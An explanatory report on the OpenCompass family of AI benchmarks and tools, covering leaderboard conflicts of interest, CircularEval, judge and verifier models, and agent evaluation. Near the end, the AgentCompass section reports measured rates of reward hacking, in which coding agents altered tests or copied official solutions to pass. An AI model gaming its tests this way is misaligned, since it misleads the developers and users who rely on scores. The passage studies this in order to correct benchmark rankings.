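Shanghai AI Laboratory develops the Intern models, ranks the companies that compete with them, and has close ties to some of those companies. SenseTime, the laboratory's partner on InternLM2, announced that SenseNova-V6.5 Pro had come first on the OpenCompass multimodal academic leaderboard, which covers models that handle images as well as text. The model scored 82.2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In the announcement, SenseTime quoted Dahua Lin as its co-founder, executive director and chief scientist. Lin had commented on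 the January 2024 ranking as a scientist at the laboratory, and Songyang Zhang had named Lin as a supervisor that spring.

This is a conflict of interest, but there is no evidence that Lin or SenseTime influenced the score. The multimodal academic leaderboard uses public test sets, so an outsider with access to SenseNova could check much of the result. It also reduces the benefit of guessing by using CircularEval, which repeats each multiple-choice question with the options in different positions and gives credit only if the model is right every time.

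A separate multimodal ranking uses private questions. ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL led its May 2025 edition with 59.85, followed by Gemini-2.5-Pro, according to 司南's *Seed1.5-VL登顶,国产闭源模型弯道超车*. That edition covered 75 models, 55 of them open. Its scores aren't comparable with SenseNova's 82.2 because the questions were different.

The rankings do not simply favor Chinese models. American models came first in January 2024 and January 2026, and in 2024 the laboratory's own scientists stressed how far Chinese models lagged in reasoning. Qwen2.5, which came first in September 2024, was made by a Chinese company, but one that competes directly with the laboratory's own InternLM. First places are limited evidence against bias, however, because bias could affect the middle of a ranking without changing the leader.

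The laboratory has also published poor results for its own models. In June 2024, the team gave papers from China's college entrance examination to seven models, including GPT-4o and open models from Alibaba, Mistral AI and the laboratory itself. All seven failed mathematics, according to Liu (2024) in *Chat GPT-4o, Six Other AI Chatbots Flunk China’s College Entrance Math Test*. On an older version of the OpenCompass academic leaderboard, the laboratory's InternLM2.5-Chat-7B scored 57.30 on IFEval. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a similar-sized model released the same month, scored 73.38, although InternLM did better on some other tests.

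The 2026 paper's table of 52 models includes no Intern models. The laboratory therefore avoids grading itself, but it still chooses the questions and weights that determine how its competitors rank. Anyone can inspect the code and rerun the public benchmarks. An independent auditor could examine the private questions and repeat some of the scoring without publishing them, but the team described no such audit in the 2024 rules or the January 2026 announcement.

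## How did one toolkit become a family of tools and benchmarks?

The developers built the first OpenCompass toolkit for models that read a text question and write a reply short enough for a simple rule to score. Models soon began to accept images, write long replies in unpredictable formats, and carry out tasks with software tools. Most of the newer OpenCompass tools and benchmarks exist because one of these abilities did not fit the original design.

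### MMBench and the problem of guessing

The work on images began with a benchmark. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) criticized both of the usual ways to test models that take images. Older public datasets usually required an exact match, so a model that answered "bike" got no credit if the listed answer was "bicycle". Human raters would accept either word, but they are expensive, and different groups may reach different results.

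MMBench uses multiple-choice questions instead. The revised version of April 2024 has 3,217 of them in English and Chinese, covering 20 abilities from locating objects to social reasoning. Student volunteers collected the questions, mostly from the internet. To check that the questions couldn't be answered without the pictures, the team gave language models the text alone and reviewed by hand any question that more than half of the models got right.

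Multiple choice has its own weakness, because a model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time. Some models also favour a particular letter. The team's remedy was CircularEval, the method of the multimodal academic leaderboard, which asks a question once per option and moves the options along one place each time. In the paper's example, the picture shows four apples and the model has to count them:

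| Attempt | A | B | C | D | Correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | C |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B |

Since all four answers must be right, a model that always answers A fails by the second attempt, and one that guesses at random succeeds on about one question in 256. The protection is weaker for questions with only two options, where random guessing succeeds one time in four. The extra computation is modest, since the software can stop at the first wrong answer.

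OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, fell from 36.7% with a single attempt to 2.6% with CircularEval, so nearly all its apparent success came from guessing or repeatedly choosing the same letter. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model that accepts images, dropped 10.8 points to 74.3%. CircularEval also made differences between models clearer. The larger version of the open model LLaVA-v1.5 led the smaller one by 2.1 points with single attempts and by 4.7 with CircularEval.

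A CircularEval score depends on a model's consistency and refusals as well as its knowledge. A model that is right 95% of the time on each attempt, independently, would pass all four only 81% of the time. GPT-4V declined to answer in 1.8% of cases, mostly when asked to name a celebrity. Liu and colleagues estimated that such refusals lowered the commercial models' scores by at most 2.4 points.

InternLM-XComposer2, one of the laboratory's own models, scored highest on the test questions, with 78.1%. The laboratory keeps the answers to those questions secret and marks other developers' submissions on its server. As with the private leaderboards, outsiders have to trust that the laboratory's model developers did not see the answers.

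### VLMEvalKit: out of the main toolkit and back

OpenCompass could run MMBench and several other image benchmarks by August 2023. On 10 December, according to the OpenCompass news log, the team released VLMEvalKit, a separate toolkit that supported more than 20 models and seven benchmarks.

*VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang et al., 2024) describes the need from a small research group's point of view. To test a model on dozens of benchmarks, the group had to gather data from many places and install programs that conflicted with one another. To compare its model with others, it often had to test those as well, because the benchmarks' creators had not done so.

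VLMEvalKit reduces this work with a standard interface for benchmarks and another for models. Each benchmark is a table that has one question per row and stores images as text, and a common function turns each row into a message that can contain both text and images. Each model has a function that takes such a message and returns a reply. This lets any model run on any benchmark, even if one of them is newly added. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Duan and colleagues counted more than 450 model configurations and 335 benchmarks. These make about 150,000 possible pairs, too many to program one by one.

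Even with the common format, models are not always compared on the same input. A model's developers can write special prompts for particular benchmarks, so two models may receive the same question in different words. If a model accepts only one image, the toolkit by default gives it the first image and drops the others.

Part of the growth came from outsiders. As an unusual incentive, anyone who makes three major contributions, such as adding a benchmark or a model, can become an author of the paper.

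For four and a half months, the main toolkit and VLMEvalKit both offered image testing. On 26 April 2024, OpenCompass withdrew the feature from the main toolkit and directed users to VLMEvalKit. The announcement gives no reason, but keeping both would have meant adding each new model and benchmark twice.

Image testing returned to the main toolkit on 25 August 2026. OpenCompass now loads image benchmarks through VLMEvalKit and uses its official scoring, so there is still only one set of benchmark code to maintain. Users can test a model on text and images in one workflow, as they could in 2023, but with far more benchmarks to choose from.

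### CompassJudger: an open judge model

The OpenCompass project also gained new text benchmarks. LawBench tests knowledge of Chinese law, from remembering statutes to applying them to cases. MathBench covers arithmetic through university mathematics and tests theory separately from application. In *BotChat* (2023), a model starts with a few human remarks and continues the conversation by writing both sides, and a judge model grades the result.

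Judge models were a growing expense. *CompassJudger-1* (Cao, Lam and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers usually relied on commercial models such as GPT-4, which charge for each use and disclose little about how they work. Open judge models existed, but most were trained for a single task and answer format, so a group using several subjective benchmarks could not rely on one judge for all of them.

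CompassJudger-1, released in October 2024, can score one reply, compare two, or write a critique. The team started from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models and trained four sizes, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on about 900,000 examples.

Many of the available examples gave only a verdict. These helped up to a point, but when the team raised their share of the training data from 66% to 83%, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on JudgerBench, the team's test for judge models, fell from 0.697 to 0.438. The model had learned to give verdicts but was losing the ability to write critiques.

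On JudgerBench as a whole, the largest CompassJudger-1 scored 0.727 and GPT-4o scored 0.818. However, GPT-4o's own verdicts were the answer key for half the test, so it automatically got full marks there. The other half used votes by human visitors to arena sites:

| Judge model | Agreement with English votes | Agreement with Chinese votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 60.8% |
| CompassJudger-1, 32 billion parameters | 61.4% | 61.2% |

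Measured against human votes, the open model did slightly worse in English and about equally well in Chinese. Neither did well, given that random guessing would score about 50%. Judge models tend to favour longer replies, so the team had made the test harder by including cases in which voters preferred the shorter one.

A second version followed in July 2025. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a larger model write several analyses of each pair of replies and kept only those that reached the known correct verdict. The new 7-billion-parameter model averaged 72.1% on four tests of judging, up from 55.7% for its predecessor and level with the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The answer key for one of those tests was the majority verdict of three large language models, so a high score there shows agreement with other models, not necessarily with people.

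### The cascade evaluator

On 1 April 2025, OpenCompass added the cascade evaluator for questions with known answers. It checks each reply with a simple matching rule and sends only those marked wrong to a judge model, because having the model check every reply would be slow and expensive.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 mathematics questions and the rule accepts 700 of the answers. The judge model then checks only the remaining 300 instead of all 1,000. If it accepts 150 of them, the final score is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%. These proportions match a sample result in OpenCompass' user guide *LLM as Judge Evaluation*.

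The judge can only raise the score, so a lenient judge is a problem. If it accepted the 150 correct answers and also one in ten of the 150 wrong ones, the score would rise to 86.5%. An error of that size could reverse the ranking of two models a point apart.

### CompassVerifier

The cascade therefore needs a judge that is good at comparing a reply with a known answer. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP, introduced a family of models trained specifically for this. General-purpose judges often needed a new prompt for each benchmark and still made mistakes. For example, a judge may accept an unsimplified formula because it is mathematically equal to the correct answer, even though the question asked for a simplified one.

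To find difficult cases, the team used OpenCompass to collect more than 1.3 million replies from 53 models. It then filtered them in stages:

1. Three Qwen2.5 models judged every reply. The team discarded cases on which they all agreed, as too easy.
2. DeepSeek-V3 judged the rest several times with different prompts. Cases on which its verdicts agreed became training data.
3. After removing duplicates and unsuitable questions, people labelled about 5,000 of the cases still in dispute.

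A final selection produced VerifierBench, a test of 2,817 replies. Of these, 1,092 were correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid, for example because the reply broke off or the question was faulty. Most of the disputed replies were wrong, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that judge models may be too lenient.

In the main experiment, each judge received a question, the reference answer and a reply, and had to output a verdict without writing out any reasoning. The team counted invalid replies as incorrect and averaged the results across mathematics, general reasoning, knowledge and science.

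| Judge model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 70.3% |
| xVerify-8B, a specialised rival | 80.8% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 69.8% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 83.4% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 87.7% |

Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is here, because a judge that rejected every reply would be right on about 61% of the test. That judge would score zero on F1, which combines the share of accepted replies that were correct with the share of correct replies that the judge accepted. Mathematics was the hardest area even for the largest CompassVerifier, at 84.1% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for knowledge.

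The test favoured CompassVerifier in two ways. The team had chosen cases on which the Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-V3 disagreed, which lowered those models' scores. CompassVerifier had also trained on other cases from the same collection. A better comparison is the difficult part of VerifyBench, a test from a different group of researchers. CompassVerifier-7B had a smaller but still clear lead there, scoring 88.1% against 83.2% for xVerify-8B and 81.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

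The team also used CompassVerifier to train Qwen3-4B, a small base model, rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted its answer. This is close to Guangtao Zhai's plan to combine evaluation with training. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the model scored 2.7% before training, 8.9% after training with a rule-based checker, and 21.2% after training with CompassVerifier-7B. AIME answers are whole numbers, so lenient grading is unlikely to explain this improvement.

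### T-Eval: testing the use of tools

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, for instance by searching the web or running programs. Scoring only the final result can hide where the agent went wrong. An agent that fails to book a train may have planned badly, chosen the wrong tool or misread the tool's output.

T-Eval, which the team released on 22 December 2023, tests these steps separately. *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025), which used T-Eval to test its own training method, lists the benchmark's six parts as planning, reasoning, retrieving the right tool, understanding it, giving it instructions and reviewing the outcome. It reports 23,305 test cases, with an average of 5.8 tool calls per query. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a paper on measuring agents, cited T-Eval as late as October 2026.

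### AgentCompass: separating the model from its software

By 2026, agents could work on a programming problem for a long time, reading files, editing code and running tests. Each agent benchmark tended to come with its own software for all this. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCompass*, include OpenCompass and VLMEvalKit among the general-purpose toolkits that lack built-in support for such interactive work. Their new toolkit divides an evaluation into three parts that users can change independently:

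- The benchmark supplies the tasks and the scoring rule. In a programming benchmark, a task might be to fix a reported bug.
- The harness is the software that lets the model act. It passes the model's commands on, returns the results and keeps track of the exchange.
- The environment is the place where the commands run, such as an isolated container on one computer or a large cluster.

To score an agent, the software can apply the agent's changes to a clean copy of the program in a fresh environment and run the tests there, so leftovers from the agent's workspace do not affect the result.

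The AgentCompass paper came out on 15 July 2026, when the toolkit supported more than 20 benchmarks. The laboratory had already used it to evaluate its own Intern-S agents. By the public announcement on 30 September, OpenCompass listed more than 30 benchmarks and more than ten harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

One experiment gave the same models the same programming tasks through two different harnesses. These are the scores of four models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which asks agents to repair software in several programming languages:

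| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.00 | 77.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.33 | 78.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.44 | 61.78 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.00 | 63.00 |

DeepSeek led Gemini by 28 points with Mini-SWE-agent, but Gemini was slightly ahead with OpenHands. Each score is an average of three runs, so chance is unlikely to explain a swing that large. A ranking of agents is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which harness was used, just as older benchmark scores were hard to interpret without the prompt.

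Chen and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. It might alter the tests that check its work or copy the official solution. The team examined passing solutions produced with Mini-SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, they found suspicious behaviour in 39.1% of those by the Chinese model GLM-5.2, 9.7% of those by Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.8% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, GLM's rate fell to 9.8%, and Gemini had the highest rate, at 22.0%.

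GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro by 78.8 to 66.2. If every suspicious solution counted as a failure, GLM would fall to about 48 and Claude to about 60, reversing their order. That is the harshest possible correction, because the team counted any action that looked like hacking, whether or not it helped the agent pass, and some of those agents would have solved the task anyway.

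### Size and activity in October 2026

In late October 2026, Ecosyste.ms counted 52 repositories under the OpenCompass account on GitHub. The main toolkit had 7,554 stars, 894 forks, and 1,279 commits by 209 contributors. In the preceding year, 63 people had made 254 of those commits, compared with an earlier average of about 430 a year, so work on the main toolkit had slowed. Some of the effort probably moved to VLMEvalKit and AgentCompass, which have their own repositories.

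These figures show that the software is well known and that people still maintain it, but they are much weaker evidence of how much people use it. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, and a fork is a copy of the code that its owner may never run. Ecosyste.ms recorded 3,033 downloads from PyPI in a month, but that total can include repeated downloads by automated systems, and it omits users who copy the code directly from GitHub. Users and developers opened only 27 of the project's 692 issues (bug reports and requests) in the past year, which could mean fewer users or fewer bugs. A company that tests its models with OpenCompass every day on its own computers might not appear in any of these counts.
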